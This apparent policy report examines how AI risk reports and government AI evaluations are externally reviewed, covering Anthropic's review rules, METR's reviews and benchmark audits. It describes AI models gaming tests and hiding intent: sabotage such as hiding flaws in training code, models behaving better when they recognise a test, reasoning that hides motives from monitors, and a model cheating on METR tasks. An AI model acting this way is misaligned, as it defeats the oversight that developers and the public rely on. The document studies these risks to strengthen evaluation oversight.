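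*In Defense of Regulatory Peer Review* proposes rigorously reviewing a random sample of agency decisions to find out how often agencies overstate their science. If reviewers examined 50 of an agency's 1,000 decisions and found that five overstated the science, the true share would probably be between 3% and 22%. Even that rough figure would be better than anything either side of the debate has now, and agencies might take more care if any decision could be chosen. Melberth and Bass (2008), in *Comment One on In Defense of Regulatory Peer Review*, welcomed the attempt to establish the size of the problem before prescribing a solution, although they distrusted heavy reliance on review. The proposal deserves a trial, but it would not measure how much reviewers improve the science.

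The critics' case is strongest against a rule that every agency must review everything in the same way. Ruhl's *Prescribing the Right Dose of Peer Review for the Endangered Species Act* considers whether peer review could be counterproductive, depending on how much of it is used. But the Reactor Safety Study is good evidence that review can do more than cause delay or provide a show of scrutiny.

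### Conditions for success

Most advice on external review, including much of that in the earlier sections, is based on argument and individual cases. The table separates this advice from what researchers have measured.

| Condition | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Use several reviewers | Individual journal reviewers found about a quarter to a third of planted errors | Low individual rate measured in journals; gain from adding reviewers only argued |
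| Don't count on signatures or short training to catch errors | Trials by Godlee and colleagues and Schroter and colleagues | Measured in journals |
| Choose reviewers with different skills | People with the same training probably miss the same errors | Only argued |
| Allow enough time, with the code and data | The Lewis group's difficulty in tracing calculations; experience in fisheries | Only argued |
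| Avoid reviewers with ties to the result | Some financial ties go with different votes on drug committees | Association measured for votes; effect on reviews of models only argued |
| Let reviewers question assumptions and uncertainty | The Reactor Safety Study | Only argued |
| Have someone other than the producer judge the replies | The count by Greenwald and colleagues | Neglect of advice measured at one agency; the remedy only argued |
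| Finish before people rely on the result | Three years of quoting the reactor figures | Only argued |

Of the untested conditions, reviewers' time and access would be the easiest to study. An agency could plant ten errors in a copy of an old model and pay two groups of reviewers to find them. One group would get the report and two hours, and the other would get the code, the data and several days. Comparing how many errors each group found would show whether a quick reading of the report is enough, in which case agencies could save a good deal of money.

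## How AI evaluations have been externally reviewed so far

External review of AI evaluations is new, and the clearest published examples come from companies rather than governments. Since 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had an outside group review three of its reports on their risks. Both the reviews and Anthropic's rules for them are public, so readers can judge them by the same standards as EPA's review of its climate estimates.

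When a company reports on its own model, it is the commissioning body, the producer and the developer. A reviewer then needs to be independent of only one organisation, but that organisation controls nearly all the evidence.

### Testing, auditing and reviewing

Outside checks on AI come in several forms, and only one of them is external review in the sense used so far.

An outside group can test AI systems itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. METR is therefore the producer of this assessment, and its report could itself need external review.

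An auditor checks whether a developer did what it promised. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedural commitments. The auditor looks at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that Anthropic published a risk report on time without judging whether the risk is low.

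A reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the conclusions of an evaluation or risk report that someone else wrote. This is the activity that matches the procedure described in the earlier sections.

People often confuse these activities, sometimes to a company's advantage. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had run informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and had no right to share its findings with outsiders. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect whether the models were released. To interpret a claim that outsiders "evaluated" a model, readers need to know what the outsiders did.

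### Anthropic's rules for external review

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

**When a review is compulsory.** Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that its contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body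 that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, can also request a review of any Risk Report. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post on the August 2026 report, the trust had not requested one. The post recommends that it do so next time.

The two conditions seem to be based on the idea that a reviewer stands in for readers who can't see the evidence. That is a good reason for review. Another is that most readers can't judge a technical argument even when they can see all of it, which is why the OMB Bulletin requires review of influential work even if the agency publishes everything. Under Anthropic's rules, a badly argued report on a very dangerous model would not need a review if the report was fully public.

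Anthropic also decides whether a model is highly capable. The test for whether a report is significantly redacted has more safeguards. The chief executive, the official responsible for the policy, the board or the trust can each declare that it is, and at least 200 employees see the full text and could object. But the test covers only what Anthropic removes from a report. It may not catch evidence that the report never included, which mattered in METR's review of May 2026.

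Reviewers need experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including the ways such evaluations can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid. Anthropic, for example, rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. Read literally, this rule would still allow a firm that earns 90% of its income from AI companies.

The conflict rules are stricter. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may be a relative, romantic partner or housemate of anyone who works there. These are minimum requirements, and they don't mention friendship, past employment or earlier joint research. A scientist who left Anthropic last year and sold her shares would satisfy them. The National Academies would publish her former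 job, but Anthropic's rules don't require anyone to publish reviewers' ties.

Anthropic proposes the reviewers, consults its board and needs the trust's approval. The trust gained this power only in April 2026, with version 3.2 of the policy, according to Anthropic (2026). Requiring approval is a useful check on a company that picks its own reviewers, but a weaker one than in US fisheries, where a contractor chooses the reviewers.

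The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has normally approved the report and made any decisions that depend on it. The company says it will try to schedule the external review before the board's review, and may later require this. OMB would regard the current order as a serious weakness, because a reviewer who finds a problem has to persuade people to reverse a decision.

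**What reviewers answer.** The policy gives reviewers four topics:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning is
- whether they disagree with any key claim, and why
- what would reduce the risks further

This is a good charge to reviewers. The policy sets the same topics for every Risk Report, which makes it harder to tailor the topics to hide a weak point in one report. The question about disagreement lets reviewers challenge any important assumption, and they may also publish concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review. The main weakness is that the charge doesn't include a request to check the underlying data or rerun any of the tests.

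Reviewers also judge the redactions, a task with no real equivalent in the OMB Bulletin. They see the full report, apart from anything the company must withhold for legal reasons. Without revealing the hidden text, they tell the public how extensive the redactions are, whether the stated reasons are fair, whether the balance between secrecy and openness is reasonable, and whether any hidden passage matters to their disagreements. This may be the most valuable part of the review for readers who never see the full text.

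Anthropic's rules on external review don't require it to respond to its reviewers in public, and its next Risk Report doesn't have to cover earlier reviews. An American agency must publish a response to the review of an upper-tier document, but Anthropic could accept, reject or ignore a criticism without explanation and still comply with its policy.

The company describes the whole arrangement as an experiment, since no established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

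### METR's money and ties

METR carried out all three of the published reviews described here. It is funded by donations, and in its public conflict-of-interest policy it promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it couldn't remove. It does not accept donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. Barnes writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has never accepted payment from those companies for running evaluations.

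METR does accept access to AI companies' models and free use of them, which it needs for its evaluations and other research. Anthropic can't punish an unwelcome review by cancelling a fee, but it could become less helpful when METR next wants to study a model. METR also competes with AI companies for staff, according to Barnes, so some of its reviewers might one day want jobs at the companies they criticise. Neither tie would disqualify METR under Anthropic's rules or those of the Academies. Few groups can do this work, and almost any replacement would have similar ties.

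The reviews identify the reviewers only as "a small team within METR". Readers know which organisation is responsible, but can't match a comment to a reviewer's expertise the way they could with EPA's seven economists and climate scientists.

### The first two reviews

The first review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions an AI system takes on its own initiative that could contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a flaw in code that its developer will use to train the next model. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not fully negligible. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own policy.

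For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the full report, the redacted version, and a critique by an internal Anthropic team. It also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal its abilities. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

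This questioning uncovered a mistake that a reviewer who only read the draft would have been very unlikely to find. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on reading that text. If training rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning, the text predicts its behavior less reliably. Anthropic had told METR that its training created negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

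METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that the model might act on bad motives without writing them down, so Anthropic's tests could miss them. It also thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling out that the model had behaved better because it recognised a test. METR found the redactions reasonable, but it could not verify some of the numbers Anthropic supplied, including estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model.

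An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. The public learned how many issues the earlier draft listed, but not what all of them were.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) fixed this problem. It examined a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, as METR received it on 11 February 2026. Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR then reviewed the revised version. METR published both reviews in March, with a list of the issues that the revision had resolved. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review because it covers the original report.

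METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections were that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests as artificial, and that the report had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic's main evidence on the second point was a survey of 16 employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. Comparing this review with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which was based on the revised text, shows that Anthropic's changes resolved two significant and six minor issues but neither of the main objections.

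METR judged all five redactions in the report acceptable. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, and that the label on another should have mentioned the company's own security as well as public safety. These small objections suggest that METR compared each redacted passage with the reason given for it.

### The review of May 2026

In the third review, METR examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, on the risk that AI could automate scientific research and so lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. This review is the most instructive because METR accepted that conclusion but not Anthropic's argument for it.

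Most of the company's tests of how well the model could work alone had become too easy to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on the same survey of 16 employees. They judged whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The company reasoned that if the model could not do that, it could not automate research as a whole.

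METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, every one of them would have chosen it, and the result would have looked like unanimous reassurance.
- Five of the 16 first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, but not the people whose answers were reassuring.
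- The company then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question.
- The survey told employees that it would help to decide whether the model had reached a particular danger level. A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR was also sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments with programmers. It added that even if full automation is unlikely, AI might still speed up research dramatically while people choose the direction.

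The public would not have been able to see some of these faults. The report had no redactions for METR to assess, but it left out the survey's questions, which Anthropic gave METR privately. A test based only on redactions could have classified this report as open.

In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because it had measured the model's abilities itself, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's private information also helped, but METR did not consider it enough without this other evidence.

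This is a sensible way to reach a judgment, since a poor argument can have a true conclusion. But METR could count the months of public use only because its review came after Anthropic had released the model. Before release, METR says, it would have asked for much more information and might have raised some of its objections to the most serious level. Evidence from public use would also be unavailable for a model that a company uses only internally. The review therefore supports the conclusion about Opus 4.6 but gives much less reason to trust the method for a more capable successor.

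For each important claim, METR rates the reasoning and the information separately, then states whether it agrees. The separate ratings make this distinction easy to see, whereas a single verdict of "agree" would have hidden the problem.

METR's review also did not look deeply into Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, so that its employees' experience would give early warning. METR thought this was likely, but it lacked the expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity to examine it further. Adding one specialist in these areas from another organisation would have helped, just as the hospital-bed panel needed someone who understood length of stay.

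| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
| From official start to the version sent for clearance or published | 69 days | 21 days | 52 days |
| Agreed with the main conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of outside evidence |
| Effect of Anthropic's revisions | Many issues addressed before publication | Two significant and six minor issues resolved | One significant and one minor issue expected to be resolved |
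| Anthropic's control over publication | Check for confidential material | Redactions and a general veto | Redactions and a general veto |

Only the March review would have met the 30-day limit in the current policy, and METR already knew a lot about Anthropic's models. A new reviewer would probably struggle to question staff, wait for answers and write a careful report in that time.

The entry on revisions for May also needs some care, because METR's updated review leaves out two issues that Anthropic was expected to correct but had not yet corrected when METR wrote it. Anthropic was expected to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its account of the survey question. METR promised another update if the new text differed in ways that mattered, and it also published the original review, so readers can check whether the corrections were made. It would still have been better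 to wait for the new text.

The most troubling feature of the 2026 reviews is that Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of either one, which gives a reviewer a reason to be gentle. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which was a partial safeguard because people would have noticed if no review had followed. Anthropic did not use the veto, and its checks led to only one change, in March, when METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about how the company trains its models. METR wants future checks to cover only confidential material, and version 3.4 of the policy seems to promise this by letting reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential.

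### Government institutes

Several governments now have bodies for testing AI. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science department, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. These bodies often come up in discussions of "independent" evaluation, and they are independent of AI developers. External review means that someone independent of these bodies checks their work.

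Much of the cooperation around these bodies doesn't address that. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Working together may have helped each institute catch the other's mistakes, but both produced the result, so neither was an outside reviewer. Journal review comes closer, though it has the limits described earlier. In December 2025, for instance, Science published a study of AI and political persuasion led by researchers at the British institute.

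Reviews of company reports can also touch on a government evaluation without examining it. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 mentioned tests by the British institute, in which earlier models had often refused to help with AI safety research. In reviewing Anthropic's argument, METR questioned what had caused the newer model to improve, but it did not review how the institute had run its tests.

METR would be an obvious candidate to review the institutes' work, but it lists a partnership with the British institute, membership of a consortium run by the American standards agency, and technical assistance to the EU AI Office. These ties don't show that it has reviewed any of the institutes' evaluations, and they could make it less independent if it did. It would have to disclose them and not review any evaluation it had helped to design.

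To tell whether an institute's evaluation had a proper external review, a reader needs to find the charge to the reviewers, their names, their comments and the institute's response. Thanking outside experts for their feedback in a technical report is not a substitute for these records; the Energy Department's climate report also thanked its reviewers. For the American centre, a reader can start with its parent agency's public agenda of planned peer reviews, which the OMB Bulletin requires for influential documents. Britain's Aqua Book covers the British institute's analysis but lets the department decide how independent the checking should be.

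### New duties for outside checks

Recent rules on outside checks mostly concern developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, also asks them to have qualified outsiders test these models, but it doesn't require another expert to review the tests. A company can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. It must send the AI Office any reports from outside evaluators.

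California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by stating that none were.

President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and provides for an external auditor. An auditor of a company's internal controls would check its conduct, not its risk assessment.

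None of these measures requires a government to have its own AI evaluations reviewed. The EU's law lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but those experts would produce the evaluation rather than review it. For evaluations that American agencies publish, the main rule is still the OMB Bulletin, which has an exemption for national security.

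## Running an external review of a government AI evaluation

An agency that tests an AI system can use most of the procedure for reviewing other government models. It still has to ask good questions, find people who can answer them, publish their answers and reply. Steps work badly for AI evaluations if they depend on a result staying true for years or on reviewers being able to rerun the work whenever they like.

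| Step | Does the usual procedure work? | Main change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what needs review | Yes | A new version of the system counts as new work |
| Writing the charge | Yes | Add questions on grading, cheating and the developer's role |
| Timing | Needs changing | Review the method before the agency receives the system |
| Public comment | Needs changing | Take comments on the method, because there is little time later |
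| Choosing reviewers | Needs changing | Vet a list of people in advance |
| Conflicts of interest | Needs changing | Ask about shares in developers and reliance on their access |
| Rerunning the results | Often breaks down | Regrade saved work instead |
| Publishing the reviews | Needs changing | Hold back some test items |
| Response document | Yes | The developer may correct facts but doesn't approve the text |

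### The available guidance and whose interests it reflects

No guide seems to cover exactly how to run an external review of a government AI evaluation, but three recent documents cover parts of the process. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole AI companies and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

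| Level | Length | Access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | More of the system, internal records, interviews with staff | Undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
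| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including any decision or process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain and that nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI generally, with the leading companies moving to AAL-2 soon.

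A review of one government test is much narrower than an audit of a company, but its reviewers can likewise state what they could have missed. If they see only saved test results, they have less access to the system than AAL-1 requires and must rely on the developer's account of how it trained the model.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, usefully distinguishes between rerunning a test, reviewing its method, and judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The third document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. It explains how to run tests that a computer can grade, but does not cover how to interpret the results or how to test agents,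 which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools.

Each group's advice suits its own position. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that test AI systems and would get more work if audits became routine. The Frontier Model Forum wants outsiders to receive "only the minimum information necessary" and would let developers decide when and how deeply to involve them. The network's members run evaluations, and their guidance has far more on producing a good test than on answering critics of one. An agency could reasonably take its access terms from Brundage and colleagues, its types of review from the forum, and its record-keeping from the network.

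### A developer that controls access

The developer decides which version of a system the agency gets and on what terms. It may have a commercial interest in a high score on some capabilities, such as programming, and a low score on others, such as helping with cyberattacks.

Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can't monitor, and they want the developer to promise not to train its models on the test items. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should assume the worst. Developers object that wider access risks leaks of valuable or dangerous information. Technical protections may eventually help. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

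The agency should negotiate the reviewers' access at the same time as its own. Otherwise, its contract with the developer may forbid showing the results to outsiders. The developer can have a few days to point out factual errors and confidential details, and its comments should go into the published record. It shouldn't have a veto. Anthropic's veto was the main weakness of METR's 2026 reviews for the company.

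Reviewers who test a public version without the developer's agreement may also need legal protection. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where speakers called for legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators.

### Too few experts without ties

Many people who understand advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, and former employees of private companies often can't sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the audited company but let others take part if they disclose their shares. They also suggest giving recent employees narrow supporting roles. The objection is that a shareholder in a supporting role can still influence the result. However, the National Academies' $15,000 limit would exclude many of these people.

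A review of a government test can usually follow the stricter rule, because much of the work doesn't require an AI specialist. An experienced programmer can tell whether a fix works, and a statistician can check a margin of error. The shortage of AI specialists mainly affects questions about how models behave under test, and one specialist may be enough for those.

A standing panel, like EPA's chemicals committee, would save recruitment time, but its members may grow close to the agency and the developers. Brundage and colleagues prefer a large and varied pool to a small set of repeat auditors. A good compromise would be a vetted list of about 20 people, from which a contractor picks four for each review, with nobody serving twice in a row. If the four write separate letters, the agency generally avoids the delays caused by the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

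Groups that test AI may also depend on developers for income. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million, based on leading companies' spending at the time. Koivula is a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie is at SaferAI, and both organisations work on AI risks.

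The fund would stop a developer from punishing an assessor by cancelling a contract. But its money would still come mainly from developers, and Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start it. If contributions were voluntary, companies could stop paying after a few unfavourable reports. For a government evaluation, the agency can pay the reviewers from its own budget, so the fund would be more useful for supporting the organisations they work for.

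### Secret tests

Agencies have good reasons to keep test items secret. Developers could train their models on published items, which would make later scores meaningless, and some items about weapons or hacking could help an attacker. American agencies can sometimes use the OMB Bulletin's national security exemption to avoid review altogether, but secrecy only justifies limiting who reviews the work.

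Reviewers with security clearances can examine the dangerous items. Brundage and colleagues mention clearances only for their highest level. For other sensitive material, they suggest monitored devices and work on company premises. An agency could adapt this by having reviewers work in its own offices. Clearances take time to get and shrink an already small pool of reviewers. People who have them often work for the government or its contractors, which makes them less independent of the agency. One or two cleared reviewers could check the dangerous items while the others review the method using harmless examples.

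The agency can publish the material in stages. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for things like dangerous data and methods of defeating safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted or summarised report and giving the full text to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

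But an agency can easily forget a promise to publish the rest later, and it may withhold embarrassing material along with dangerous material. It should therefore set a date for releasing old test items and, as Anthropic does, have the reviewers publicly assess the redactions.

### Models that change or disappear

EPA's climate review took about 22 months from the call for nominations to the published response. A developer may replace a model within weeks, so a review at that pace could describe a model that is no longer in use.

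The best remedy is to review the method before testing starts. OMB and the Frontier Model Forum both consider such reviews most valuable early. The international network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they receive the model. Once reviewers have approved a method, the agency can use it on several models, and reviewers need to check only the new results each time.

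The agency still needs a review of the results. The forum acknowledges that a method review can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs, and the audits described below show that experts can approve a test item that later turns out to be faulty.

Each conclusion should also state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and lapse when these change in a way that matters, as Brundage and colleagues propose. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be, and if every small update counted, no result would last a month. An agency can at least name the version it tested and, if it cites the result for a later version, explain why it should still apply.

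Once the developer withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the test. Reviewers can still regrade what the model did if the agency has kept a record of it. The international network tells evaluators to save everything the model received and produced, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the test code. These records can't show whether the model would have done better with clearer instructions or more time. The agency can ask the developer to keep the tested version available until the review ends. That costs money and means securing an old model for longer, but it is a modest request for a month-long review.

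### Faults that reviewers should look for

Several well-known AI tests have turned out to contain serious errors, even though experts had checked them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model reads a problem description, edits the code, and passes if the edited code satisfies tests the model can't see. Three engineers had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

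OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. In another, the description covered only one of three related bugs, but the tests checked the fixes for all three. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could recall details of some problems or their solutions, which suggests the models had seen them in training.

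The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard problems, so it amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The audit didn't cover the other 362. OpenAI looked only at problems where its model struggled, so it was bound to find mostly errors that made scores too low. A company that sells models has an obvious interest in finding such errors.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Engineers judged 249 of them broken, while AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken in a separate review. Neither group reviewed the tasks the filter passed. Someone replying to the online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports auditing the whole set, finding 15% to 24% of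 the tasks unsolvable, and getting no answer from the maintainers.

Faulty tasks don't always lower a score. Models had passed up to 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 of its 731 tasks. Engineers called 249 of the tasks broken, which leaves 482, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken tasks. Some tests were so weak that they accepted incomplete fixes. In other cases, models may have found or remembered the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

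*TestJack* (2026) looked for errors in the other direction by trying to prove that accepted solutions were wrong. This reduced the pass rate from 80.5% to 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 51.4% to 36.4% on SWE-Bench Pro. Because the researchers examined only passes, their corrections could only lower the scores. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the accepted solutions from the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified, and every entry changed rank. Reviewers need a random sample of both passes and failures to find out how wrong a score is and in which direction.

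The answer key may also be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research group, with support from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that by June it had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Reviewers of a mathematics test should therefore solve some problems themselves before looking at the official answers.

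Even with good tasks and correct answers, an evaluation's result can depend on the scoring rule. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks, and calculated its horizon in three ways.

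| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR said that none of these was a robust measurement. It was right to report more than one number, because a reader who saw only one could not have known how much the result depended on the rule. An agency should choose its rule before testing and also publish the results under the alternative rules.

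### A worked case: 62% of 200 tasks

Suppose an agency wants to know whether government departments could use a new AI model to maintain their software. It gives the model 200 programming tasks and grades the results automatically. The model passes 124. The draft report gives its score as 62%, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, and concludes that the model "can do most routine maintenance of government software".

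**The charge.** The agency writes these questions before it selects the reviewers:

1. Do the 200 tasks represent the maintenance that departments actually need? What do they leave out?
2. Take 50 tasks at random and grade the model's saved work yourselves, before you see our grades. How many did we get wrong, and in which direction?
3. Did the model cheat, for example by finding a published solution? Give the score with cheating counted as failure (our rule), counted as success, and left out.
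4. Could the model have seen the tasks or solutions in training?
5. Did we give it suitable instructions, tools and time? Could it have done better?
6. Does our margin of error include everything that matters, including mistakes in grading?
7. What did the developer decide, see in advance or refuse to provide?
8. Do our conclusions follow from the results, and for which versions of the model? Is there anything else that readers should know?

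The charge ends by telling reviewers not to advise on whether departments should buy the model. The eighth question matters most because it lets reviewers challenge whether a test score supports a claim about government software. UK AISI reports that France's AI institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision their work will inform. An agency that followed this advice here would have chosen tasks from departments' own systems.

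**The reviewers.** A contractor picks four people from the vetted list.

| Reviewer | Why | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ito | Maintains a large open-source program | Uses the developer's product at work |
| Jones | Statistician | Grant from the agency, won in open competition |
| Khan | Tests AI agents for a non-profit group | The group gets free access from the developer |
| Lopez | Ran software maintenance for a bank | None |

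The agency publishes all these ties. Khan thinks that tests often understate what models can do, while Lopez doubts that they predict performance in a real job, so the group has some balance. Lopez coordinates the review because he has no ties. The contractor turns down Mills, an able former employee of the developer, because she owns $200,000 of its shares and can't sell them. Brundage and colleagues might have allowed her a minor role, but Khan can answer the same questions.

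Two months before testing, Ito and Jones each spend two days reviewing the plan. Khan and Lopez join later, so half the group hasn't helped shape the method. The 30 days begin when the draft report is ready.

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Reviewers receive the draft, tasks, code and saved results; they call the agency's team; Jones draws the random sample |
| 5–14 | Ito and Khan each grade 50 tasks separately, and Lopez settles disagreements; Jones checks the statistics |
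| 15–18 | Each reviewer writes a signed report, and all four approve a summary |
| 19–21 | The agency and developer check for factual errors and confidential details |
| 22–27 | The agency writes its response and revises the report |
| 28–29 | Reviewers state whether the response meets their objections |
| 30 | The agency publishes everything together |

The schedule is tight. Grading takes Ito and Khan about an hour per task, or roughly seven working days each. The schedule is feasible only because the reviewers are already on the list, the contract with the developer already covers them, and nobody has to run the model again.

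The reviewers regrade the sample of 50 tasks, of which the agency counted 31 as passes and 19 as failures. They find six wrong grades. Three passes were incomplete fixes that weak tests had accepted. In two other passes, the model had copied the solution from the project's history. One failure was a correct fix that the tests had rejected because it used a different function name.

Six errors in 50 is an error rate of 12%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 24%. How much the score changes depends on which kind of errors they are. If all six had been false passes, the best estimate would fall from 62% to 50%, and if all six had been false failures, it would rise to 74%. Here, five passes become failures and one failure becomes a pass, which leaves 27 real passes in the sample and a corrected score of 54%.

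That correction depends on only six tasks, so its margin of error is wide, and the score on the 200 tasks could be anywhere from roughly 45% to 63%. (The true ranges are slightly narrower, because the simple formulas ignore the fact that the reviewers checked a quarter of all the tasks.) The original 62% is just inside this range, so the reviewers haven't proved that it is too high, but they have shown that the agency's grading is too unreliable to support it. The agency's own margin of 55% to 69% accounted for the choice of tasks but not for grading errors.

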